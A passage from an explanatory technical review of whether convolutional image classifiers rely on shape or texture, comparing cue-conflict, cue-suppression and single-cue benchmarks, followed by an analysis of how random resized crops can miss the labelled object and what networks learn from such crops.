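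The fine-tuned network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one and 4.4 points better at detection. Geirhos and colleagues reasonably attributed the detection gain to shape, because a box around an object follows its outline. But the network trained only on stylized images, with its shape bias of 81%, was no better at detection than the ordinary network, so the gain came from combining both kinds of image.

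The fine-tuned network also probably doesn't rely much on shape, even though Geirhos and colleagues named it Shape-ResNet. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested these networks on stylized images from the 16 categories. The jointly trained network classified 91% correctly before fine-tuning and 45% afterwards, while the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 37%. Fine-tuning undid most of what the network had learned about recognising objects without their usual texture.

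A model with a high shape bias may still do poorly on other tests of shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) used pictures in which the elements of a scene together form an abstract shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images named the shape in 14.3% of cases, not far above the 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and its internal features still grouped the pictures mainly by scene.

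### Does shape bias make networks robust?

Geirhos and colleagues also proposed that relying on shape makes a network robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb a surface much more than an outline. Their evidence was mixed. In one set of tests, the network trained only on stylized images did better than the ordinary one on noise, low contrast and most other distortions, although it had never trained on them, but it did worse on blurred images. On ImageNet-C its error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's, as the table shows, and the clear improvement came from joint training.

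Stylized training makes texture useless as a cue and also exposes the network to a great variety of surfaces, so it is hard to identify which change is responsible for its effects. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two by training on edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of a photograph's contours. Edge maps contain shape and almost no texture, but they don't vary in style.

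The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Each network first trained on one type of altered image and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary images. All of them ended up with about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs. For the cue-conflict test, 100 of the original images had both a shape and a texture from the 20 classes. The shape bias in this table follows from the published counts:

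| Altered training images | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

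The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one, but it was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. The most robust network was trained on blends of stylized edge maps and photographs, and it gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization helps because it is a strong form of data augmentation, and that the increase in shape bias is mostly a by-product. Taking styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. The main pattern also held for 200 classes and for several other architectures, including ResNet-50.

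Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. It gave more shape answers, but it also gave more texture answers, so its shape bias by the usual formula is lower, at 75% against 94%. Their other test supports their description. They cut pictures into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the pieces, which should harm a network more if it relies on global shape. Accuracy fell to 28% for the edge-map network and 36% for the stylized one. Neither the number of shape answers nor the usual formula puts the six networks in the same order as their accuracy on corrupted images.

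A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks already contain usable shape features. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze all its convolutional weights, and used stylized images to retrain only the few parameters that rescale and shift its features. Out of 400 cue-conflict images, the number it classified by shape rose from 63 to 130. The network could hardly have learned new shape detectors with its convolutional weights frozen, so it must have relied more on features it already had.

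Gavrikov and Keuper examined the question on a larger scale with 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Earlier comparisons had often mixed architectures, so a difference in robustness could have come from the architecture rather than from shape bias. The 48 included networks trained with augmentations, with modern recipes, without labels, and on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors. They tested the networks on ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photographs, sketches and other artistic renderings, and adversarial examples.

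The only regular pattern across the networks was that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell as shape bias rose. Accuracy on corrupted images had no consistent relation to shape bias. The network trained only on stylized images had a shape bias of 81% and classified 39.8% of corrupted images correctly. The ordinary ResNet-50, with a shape bias of 21%, scored 41.1%. A network trained with a modern recipe scored 50.0% with a shape bias of 17%. The highest score was 59.5%, from a network that combined two strong augmentation methods and had a shape bias of 52%.

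Shape bias predicted accuracy better on sketches and paintings, as expected for pictures without photographic texture, but the correlation was only moderate. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias near 50% did best on these pictures and on adversarial examples. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that no single bias they tested explains how well a network generalizes, but noted that shape bias could still help in combination with other properties. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on robustness to corruptions, cites their study as evidence against several explanations based on such biases.

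Some training methods increase both shape bias and robustness. Lu and colleagues modelled theirs on the development of human sight, starting with blurred, low-contrast, pale images that gradually became sharper and more colourful. In a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images, this raised shape bias from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. The network with 70% shape bias was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (65.0% against 63.0%). The networks trained this way also resisted corruptions and adversarial examples better. This does not settle the dispute, because the standard tests include blur and low contrast among their corruptions, and the networks may have benefited from having seen similar images in training.

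### Training on both cues

If shape bias is not valuable in itself, there is little reason to teach a network to ignore texture. Some classes, such as lemons and oranges, are hard to tell apart without it. Li, Yu and colleagues compared a network trained to follow shape with one trained to follow texture in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020). The shape network was good at recognizing obelisks but bad at fur coats, while the texture network was good at brain coral but bad at trolleybuses, whose sides carry changing advertisements.

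Their remedy is to train on cue-conflict images and reward the network for recognising both cues. For each new image, the method picks two training photographs at random and transfers the texture of one to the other. Unlike the style of a painting, this texture belongs to an ImageNet class, so the image has two possible labels. The method mixes them:

label = γ × (shape label) + (1 − γ) × (texture label)

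Li and colleagues set γ to 0.8, so a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon is labeled 80% "chimpanzee" and 20% "lemon". The cross-entropy loss on this image reaches its minimum, 0.50, when the network predicts these same probabilities. If the network instead gave 98% to "chimpanzee" and only 1% to "lemon", the loss would be 0.94. The network also trains on the original photographs with their normal labels.

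This training raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.4% to 76.9%, and that of the deeper ResNet-152 from 78.6% to 79.8%. Part of ResNet-152's gain could come from longer training, since doubling the training time alone added 0.5 points for ResNet-152, though nothing for ResNet-50. Labels that followed only the shape or only the texture did not improve accuracy in either network. The mixed labels also lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 75.0 to 67.5 and raised its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 7.4% to 17.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 56.2% on that test but was much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

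A recent comparison of many networks, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also supports using both cues. It first shows why earlier studies disagreed about whether shape or texture goes with higher accuracy. On the original cue-conflict images, accuracy rises with texture preference among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, as Gavrikov and Keuper had found, but with shape preference among different architectures trained in the same way. When Kim and colleagues measured recognition of each cue separately, the more accurate of their ResNet-50s were better at recognising both. A ratio such as shape bias cannot show this because it does not change when both abilities improve in proportion.

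Gavrikov and Keuper tested three of Li and colleagues' ResNet-50s, which had trained on the same type of cue-conflict image and differed only in the labels. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.6% with shape labels, 48.3% with mixed labels and 41.8% with texture labels, compared with 41.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The three networks had seen equally varied surfaces, so variety alone cannot explain why the first two were more robust. A network apparently also has to learn that an object keeps its label when its surface changes. Learning this did not require a strong preference for shape, since the two more robust networks had a shape bias of only 28% and 26%.

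## Repeating the texture test with separated cues

The evidence that convolutional networks prefer texture comes largely from one set of 1,280 cue-conflict images. Since 2022, several groups have altered these images or replaced them with new tests. An ordinary ResNet-50 chooses shape over texture from 2% to 89% of the time, depending on the test. The results vary partly because the images differ and partly because the tests measure different things. A network may prefer one cue when two cues conflict and still not need that cue to recognise an ordinary photograph.

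### Objections to the images and the score

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, so an aeroplane image given the texture of clocks has that texture in the sky as well as on the fuselage. A convolutional network combines evidence from every position, so Burgert and colleagues argue that the texture class gains support just because its texture covers more of the image.

The textures also contain pieces of shape. As Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged, each bottle in their picture of many bottles has its own shape, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a bottle's neck. Kim and colleagues found signs of this mixing when they compared how well networks recognised each class in different kinds of picture. Accuracy on the texture cue partly correlated with accuracy on pure shapes. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings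 but not on silhouettes, so the shape in these images seems to be mostly local.

Many of the images are hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues noted in a footnote. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in each image, and the participants got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. In one example, elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable.

The comparison with people has another weakness, because participants clicked on icons that showed the outlines of objects. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) suggested in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* that people who noticed both cues may have chosen the shape because it matched an icon. The control group that tried to report textures still gave many shape answers, but this does not rule out that explanation, since many of the textures were hard to identify.

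The shape bias score is also flawed because it depends only on the ratio of shape to texture recognition. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues point out that the score can rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape.

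They also object to ignoring most of ImageNet's labels. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test without a rabbit category records "cat". For ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, restricting answers to the test's categories raised the average share of correct shape answers from 4% to 20%, and of correct texture answers from 21% to 30%. Because the share for shape rose more, removing the restriction would make the networks look more texture-biased.

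### Fading the background texture

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether the amount of each cue determines which one a classifier relies on. They began with ten artificial features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each class combined two of these features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish five such classes, then tested it on images that combined features from different classes.

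The network tended to classify images by the feature that covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the network's preferences reversed. When they controlled for size, they found no general preference for shape, texture or colour. A feature also lost influence if it varied more within its class, resembled a feature of another class, or was missing from some training images.

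They then applied the idea to the original cue-conflict images, using an ordinary ResNet-50. They replaced the textured background with white but kept the object's own texture. As they blended the old background back in more strongly, the model's preference for texture rose steadily. The shares of answers below are calculated from their published shape bias and the share of images classified by either shape or texture.

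| Version of the images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.1% | 51.7% | 21.4% |
| Landscape background | 32.5% | 26.3% | 55.2% |
| White background | 44.0% | 22.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 50.1% | 7.0% | 87.7% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 38.0% | 4.7% | 89.1% |

The white background tripled the number of shape answers without any change to the network. The ratio can also rise while shape answers fall. In the last row, the smallest object produced fewer shape answers than the full-size object on white but a much higher shape bias, because texture answers fell proportionally more.

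However, a white background removes texture and also strengthens the shape cue by giving the object a crisp outline. The network's true preference is therefore no more 66.3% than 21.4%, because each figure depends on the balance of cues in the test.

Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background in a similar way but used a procedure from research on children. Each trial compared a reference image with one image of the same shape and another with the same texture. Whichever of the two produced internal features more similar to the reference's counted as the network's choice. On the original images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match 2% of the time. With a white background, it did so slightly more than half the time, and a vision transformer did so 70% to 80% of the time.

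An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape in most trials, probably because the matching outlines overlapped pixel for pixel. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and all the models still favoured shape. The preference was weaker for unfamiliar shapes filled with unfamiliar textures, and some models favoured texture when those shapes were large.

These results seem to conflict with the 2018 control experiment, in which networks still classified texture-filled silhouettes on a white background more often by texture than by shape. The results probably differ because filling a silhouette erases inner contours, such as those of a cat's eyes, whereas style transfer preserves some of them.

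### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. A network that classifies 90% of the originals correctly and 45% of the altered versions keeps 50% of its accuracy. This measures how much the network depends on the cue, whereas a cue-conflict test measures which cue it follows when the cues indicate different classes.

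Their three main alterations work as follows:

- Patch shuffling rearranges the pieces of a grid, as Mummadi and colleagues did. A three-by-three grid breaks up global shape but leaves many parts whole. A six-by-six grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, breaks up local shape too.
- Bilateral filtering averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur or brickwork but keeps strong edges.
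- Greyscale conversion removes colour.

The test used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table shows how much accuracy people and a selection of the networks kept.

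| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
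| Swin transformer | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |

Disrupting local shape impaired every observer's performance by far the most. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% must come from training. The modern recipe uses longer training and stronger augmentations, some of which erase rectangles or paste in pieces of other photographs. Burgert and colleagues concede that such training may also prepare a network for the alterations used in the test.

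Their scoring was slightly strict, since an answer counted only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. Counting the most probable category instead raised the basic ResNet-50's score without local shape from 28% to 36%, but did not change the order of the four conditions.

Testing on only 16 categories may also understate how much texture matters for finer distinctions. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after texture was smoothed and 24% after local shape was disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The model relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, and unusually heavily on texture for bath towels and stingrays.

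The results were different for medical and satellite images. Burgert and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on each of five medical and five satellite collections. Removing colour caused a large drop in accuracy on most of the medical collections, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue. (The chest X-rays were already greyscale.) Texture smoothing did the most harm on satellite images, where many classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are repeating patterns. A preference measured on photographs of cats and bottles therefore does not apply to convolutional networks in general.

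### How much each alteration removes

If altering one cue lowers accuracy more than altering another, the classifier needs the first cue more only if both alterations are equally severe. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a classifier gets 4 units of evidence from texture and 3 from shape, and needs 4.5 to answer correctly. In a cue-conflict image, it chooses the class that matches the texture. A filter that removes half the texture leaves 2 + 3 = 5 units, so the classifier still answers correctly. Scrambling all of the shape leaves 4 units, so the classifier fails. It appears to need shape more, although it gets more evidence from texture.

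Something like this may have happened in the suppression tests. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, bilateral filtering left about 52% of the texture in the photographs, while six-by-six shuffling left only about 18% of the shape.

Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams from shuffled pictures onto intact photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the seams alone and 6.9% with full shuffling. The seams accounted for roughly half of its loss, and about two thirds for the ResNet-50 with modern training. Some of this effect is not an artefact, because the seams also interrupt real contours, but the figure of 28% probably overstates how much the basic network needs local shape. ConvNeXt V2 scored 91.1% with the seams alone and 34.7% after shuffling, so shuffling can also lower scores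 for reasons other than the seams.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both alterations on a common scale. They note that measures of shape such as Burgert and colleagues' can be misleading, because moving a photograph five pixels sideways lowers their scores sharply without making the object harder to identify. Their alternative estimates how much information about the category an alteration destroys.

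The method describes each image by hand-designed features and finds the directions that best separate the 16 categories in clean images. It then divides the spread between categories by the spread within them to get a separability score, J. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the share of this separability that the alteration removes:

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(clean images)

If J falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion that bends the picture without cutting it, and used Gaussian blur to weaken texture. They tested five convolutional networks at many strengths of each alteration. At similar index values, all five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had reported.

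This weakens the case that the networks rely on local shape, but does not establish that they rely on texture. Gaussian blur softens contours as well as surfaces. In the earlier measurements it left 66% of the shape, compared with 80% for bilateral filtering, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may be a loss of fine shape. Their index also depends on the chosen features, and they fitted its reference space to the same 800 clean images that provide the baseline. They limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and images they tested.

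### REFINED-BIAS: recognising each cue alone

Kim and colleagues took a third approach with REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark of 6,000 images that each contain only one cue. Ten of its 20 classes, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, have a distinctive surface.

To make a shape image, the researchers separated the object from its background, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of several sizes from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them without leaving a visible grid. They then removed unclear images by hand.

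People found these cues much easier to identify than those in the original images. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between people, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Images | Cue | Human accuracy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 87% | 0.80 |
| Cue-conflict | Shape | 78% | 0.73 |
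| Cue-conflict | Texture | 42% | 0.29 |

Each image's score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct label among all its ImageNet labels, so an image scores 1 if the correct label ranks first and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. Reporting both numbers avoids the main weakness of a ratio.

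An ordinary ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to both cues. Its scores appear below with those of networks that differ in training or architecture, and each network's shape bias on the original cue-conflict images is also included.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, mixed augmentations | 0.85 | 0.68 | 20% |
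| ResNet-50, stylized and ordinary images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias in the table, yet it recognises pure shapes less well than the ordinary ResNet-50. The network in the second row, trained on distorted, blended and partly erased photographs, recognises shape best. It also recognises texture better than the ordinary network, but its shape bias is slightly lower. Reducing the numerical precision of a network's weights had a similarly misleading effect, raising its shape bias while making it worse at recognising both cues.

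Convolutional networks with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. The receptive field is the area of the picture that can influence one of the network's final features. BagNet, with its small patches, is an extreme case. Among transformers, the standard ViT-B had a shape sensitivity of 0.72. Swin-B, which applies attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer, scored 0.80, and CMT-B, which combines attention with convolution, scored 0.89. Kim and colleagues suggest that building up from local details to the whole helps a network recognise shape, though these models also differ in other ways.

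A network may do poorly on the white-on-black contours in REFINED-BIAS because they look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet. The test also uses classes in which a single cue is decisive. When Kim and colleagues repeated it with less distinctive classes, the expected effects of shape-focused training disappeared.

They checked the benchmark partly by testing whether it showed more shape preference after training meant to increase that preference, which assumes that the training works as intended. They judged Burgert and colleagues' test less reliable by the same standard. That criticism is weak, because training can make a network better at recognising shape without making it more dependent on shape. REFINED-BIAS measures whether a cue is enough on its own, not whether the network needs that cue or which cue it follows when two conflict.

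### What survives of the 2019 claim

The original observation has been replicated on the original images, where Wolff and Wolff measured a shape bias of 21.4% for ResNet-50 and Kim and colleagues measured 22.2%, close to the published 22.1%. How much the model differs from people is less certain, because of the icons and the unclear textures. The result also doesn't generalize beyond these images, because a plain background is enough to reverse the same ResNet-50's preference for texture.

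The claim that networks make little use of global shape also holds up in Burgert and colleagues' results. Eleven of their 12 networks lost more accuracy from texture smoothing than from the disruption of global shape, even though the smoothing left about half the texture. People lost slightly more accuracy from the disruption of global shape.

Training on stylized images does not seem to have fixed this weakness. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed people and networks a photograph with two scrambled versions that kept its local patterns but not its layout. The task was to pick the odd one out, and random guessing would succeed a third of the time. People picked the original photograph in 85.5% of trials, an ordinary ResNet-50 in 69.4%, and one trained on stylized images in 52.6%, despite its high shape bias.

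Wen and colleagues concluded that stylized training teaches a network to ignore style while still relying on local details, such as an owl's eye. Their test compares a network's internal features, not its class predictions, so it does not directly measure what the network uses to classify. But it does show that a high shape bias is poor evidence of sensitivity to global shape. Attention does not guarantee that sensitivity either, since a standard vision transformer did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. A transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images scored 93.7%, higher than people.

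It is still unclear whether convolutional networks need texture more than shape. Burgert and colleagues' results point to local shape and Jiang and colleagues' to texture, and no available filter removes one without affecting the other. Both groups, like Geirhos and colleagues before them, found that ordinary convolutional networks depend heavily on small-scale detail. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which trains networks to rely more on edges, accordingly reports higher shape bias as a shift in preference and does not claim that the networks need texture less.

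## Random crops that miss the labelled object

Random cropping may contribute to the reliance on backgrounds that it was meant to reduce. A random crop sometimes contains no part of the labelled object but keeps the label, so a network can be trained to label a patch of bare grass as a cow. The effect of such crops depends on how common they are and on what a network learns from them. Researchers disagree about what it learns, and one group has argued that background-only crops are useful.

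### How PyTorch chooses a crop

The random resized crop dates back to the paper on GoogLeNet, according to *DeiT III* (2022), a paper on training vision transformers. The version in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._geometry*, part of a popular software library for neural networks, works in five steps:

1. Draw an area between 8% and 100% of the picture, with every value equally likely.
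2. Draw an aspect ratio (width divided by height) between 3/4 and 4/3. The draw is uniform in the ratio's logarithm, so wide and tall crops are equally likely.
3. Compute the width, √(area × ratio), and the height, √(area / ratio). If the rectangle doesn't fit inside the picture, start again. After ten failures, take a crop from the centre, which for a square picture is the whole picture.
4. Choose a position at random from all those that keep the rectangle inside the picture.
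5. Rescale the crop to a fixed size, usually 224 by 224 pixels.

The object's position plays no part in any of these steps, and the label stays the same.

Developers keep using these crops because they raise accuracy. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with random resized crops, and it reached a top-1 accuracy of 70.1%. Another ResNet-18, trained with one fixed central crop per photograph, reached 63.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from varying the object's position, since a third network reached 69.1% when trained on photographs shifted by up to 30% of their width and height, without any random change of scale.

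### A worked example

Suppose a square picture has sides of length 1 and contains a square object with sides of length 0.2, which covers 4% of the picture. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every crop is a square whose area is uniformly distributed between 8% and 100% of the picture's area, so its side c ranges from 0.283 to 1.

First put the object in the bottom left corner. The left edge of the crop can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 − c, and the crop reaches the object's columns only if that edge lies below 0.2. The probability of this is 0.2/(1 − c), or 1 if c is at least 0.8. The same holds for the rows, and the two positions are independent, so:

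P(crop touches corner object) = min(1, 0.2/(1 − c))²

For example, a crop with half the picture's width and height touches the object with probability (0.2/0.5)² = 0.16, so it misses the object 84% of the time.

Now put the object in the centre, where it spans 0.4 to 0.6 in each direction. A crop misses its columns only by ending before 0.4 or starting after 0.6, and a crop with a side of 0.4 or more has no room to do either. For smaller crops:

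P(crop touches central object) = ((0.2 + c)/(1 − c))²

| Side of crop | Share of picture | Misses corner object | Misses central object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 92% | 49% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 89% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 84% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 56% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0% | 0% |

The overall miss rate is an average over all crop areas. For the corner object, the crops that cover at least 64% of the picture always touch it. They account for 0.36 of the 0.92 range of areas, or 39% of crops. For the rest, a small change in area equals 2c times a small change in c, so their contribution is:

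∫ (0.2/(1 − c))² × 2c dc = 0.08 × [1/(1 − c) + ln(1 − c)], from c = 0.283 to c = 0.8

This comes to 0.08 × (3.391 − 1.062) = 0.186. The probability that a crop includes any of the object is therefore (0.186 + 0.36)/0.92 = 0.594, so about 41% of crops miss it completely.

Only crops that cover less than 16% of the picture can miss the central object. They make up 0.08/0.92, or 8.7%, of all crops. The same kind of integral shows that 29% of them miss it, which is about 2.5% of all crops.

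Raising the minimum crop area to 64% would ensure that every crop includes some of the object in either position, though possibly only a sliver.

PyTorch's actual routine misses somewhat more often because it also draws oblong crops. Large oblongs often don't fit in a square picture and have to be redrawn, which makes large crops rarer. With the default settings, the routine misses the corner object about half the time and the central one about 3% of the time. An oblong that covers 64% of the picture can still miss the corner object, so the minimum crop area would have to be 80% to rule out a miss.

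### What a background-only crop teaches

A crop that shows only grass gives the network nothing but grass to go on. Suppose the network cannot tell a set of such crops apart and gives "cow" the same probability p for all of them. If a share q of these crops has the label "cow", the average cross-entropy loss is:

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of the loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q, and positive when p is above q. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's output, p, equals the frequency of the label, q. The same is true with more than two classes.

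For example, suppose that out of 100 grass-only crops, 60 come from photographs labelled "cow", 25 from "sheep" and 15 from "horse". A network that assigns each class a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10. If it outputs 60%, 25% and 15% instead, the loss falls to 0.94, the lowest possible value, and the network classifies bare grass as "cow".

A network trained on whole photographs could in principle bring the loss to zero by recognising the animals and ignoring the grass. If some training crops show only grass, it can reach the lowest loss only by also learning which animals tend to appear on grass. This holds only when backgrounds differ between classes, as they do in ImageNet-9. If all classes appeared on grass equally often, the best prediction for a grass-only crop would favour none of them.

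However, the derivation covers only crops without the object, so it does not show what the network does when a cow stands on a beach. A network could learn to use the animal when one is visible and the background only when none is. Random cropping also produces close-ups of cows with no grass, which favour reliance on the animal. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

### How often crops miss in ImageNet

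In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) drew 100 random crops from each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, using the standard minimum crop area of 8% of the image, and compared them with the bounding boxes of the labelled objects. About 8% of the crops did not touch a box. This lies between the two results of the worked example, which makes sense because most photographers put the subject near the middle and many subjects fill more than 4% of the frame.

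If ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs are similar, each pass through them includes about 100,000 crops that miss the object. Over 300 passes, the number that Yun and colleagues used, an average photograph would produce 24 such crops. The real number is probably a little higher, since a crop can touch the corner of a box without including any of the object.

Yun and colleagues also report that only 23.5% of crops had an intersection over union above 50% with the object's box. This measure is the area that the crop and the box share, divided by the total area they cover together. A crop with a low value can still have a correct label. A close-up of a cow's flank that lies entirely inside the cow's box has a value of 25% if the box is four times as large, and so does a crop of the whole picture if the box fills a quarter of it. The other 76.5% of crops therefore include many that are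 correctly labelled.

A crop that misses the labelled object may contain an object of another class. One photograph in the study is labelled "ox" but also shows a barn and a fence, which are both ImageNet classes. A crop of the barn trains the network to classify barns as "ox". *DeiT III* illustrates crops that miss the labelled object with a zebra photograph, where one crop has no zebra, and a train photograph, where three crops have no train.

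Photographs with several classes are common in ImageNet, although estimates vary. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a new annotation of 625 classes in which roughly 40% of the images had more than one valid label and about 5% had none. In ReaL, an earlier set of corrected labels, only 16% of images have more than one label. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), the official label usually comes from the search query that found the photograph, and it often doesn't name the most prominent object. When the labelled object isn't the most prominent one, a random crop is more likely to miss it than the worked example's central case suggests.

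### The argument for background-only crops

Takahashi, Matsubara and Uehara (2018), in *Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs*, described the same effect and welcomed it. Their method, RICAP, cuts one piece from each of four training photographs and joins the pieces into one picture. The label mixes the four classes in proportion to the area of each piece. If a piece labelled "cow" fills 20% of the new picture, the label is 20% "cow", even if the piece shows only grass.

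Takahashi and colleagues reasoned that a crop that misses the labelled object makes the network associate the background with the class, and that this "does not limit the performance of the CNN but improves it". Even a background that two classes share can help the network classify an image. Sky, for example, suggests a bird or an aeroplane and makes most other classes less likely.

On ImageNet, RICAP lowered the top-1 error of a wide residual network from 21.90% to 21.08% after 100 passes through the training data, and from 21.84% to 20.33% after 200. But these figures don't show that background-only pieces caused the improvement, because Takahashi and colleagues did not train a version that excluded them. Mixup, which blends two pictures pixel by pixel instead of joining pieces, reached almost the same error, 20.39%, after 200 passes.

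Takahashi and colleagues' direct evidence is a set of activation maps, which mark the regions that contribute most to a class's score. They cut pieces of pure background from three photographs of distant objects and combined them with pieces of other photographs. For the class of the photograph that the background came from, the RICAP network's map highlighted the background piece, while an ordinary network's map was spread over many regions. In the uncut photographs, the RICAP network's maps highlighted the objects. Takahashi and colleagues concluded that the network uses objects when they are clearly visible and other clues, such as backgrounds, when they are not.

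That would be a sensible way to use context, but three pictures are very little evidence for it. None of them shows an object on a misleading background, so they don't show whether the classifier would rely on the object or the background when the two conflict. The accuracy figures don't show this either, because ImageNet's test photographs have the same kinds of background as its training photographs. RICAP's argument therefore doesn't rule out reliance on shortcuts.

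### ReLabel: a separate label for every region

Yun and colleagues kept the random crops and changed the labels. Their method, ReLabel, gives each crop a localized label, computed from the part of the photograph it covers. Marking every object in 1.28 million photographs by hand would have cost too much, so they used a strong existing classifier, EfficientNet-L2, to produce the labels. It had been trained on a much larger collection of photographs before learning ImageNet's classes.

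A convolutional classifier of this kind normally averages its features over all positions and then computes one score per class. Yun and colleagues removed the averaging and computed the scores separately at each position. This gives a 15-by-15 grid for every photograph, with 1,000 class scores in each cell. Storing the full grids would take more than a terabyte, so they kept only the five highest-scoring classes per photograph, which reduced the total to 10 gigabytes.

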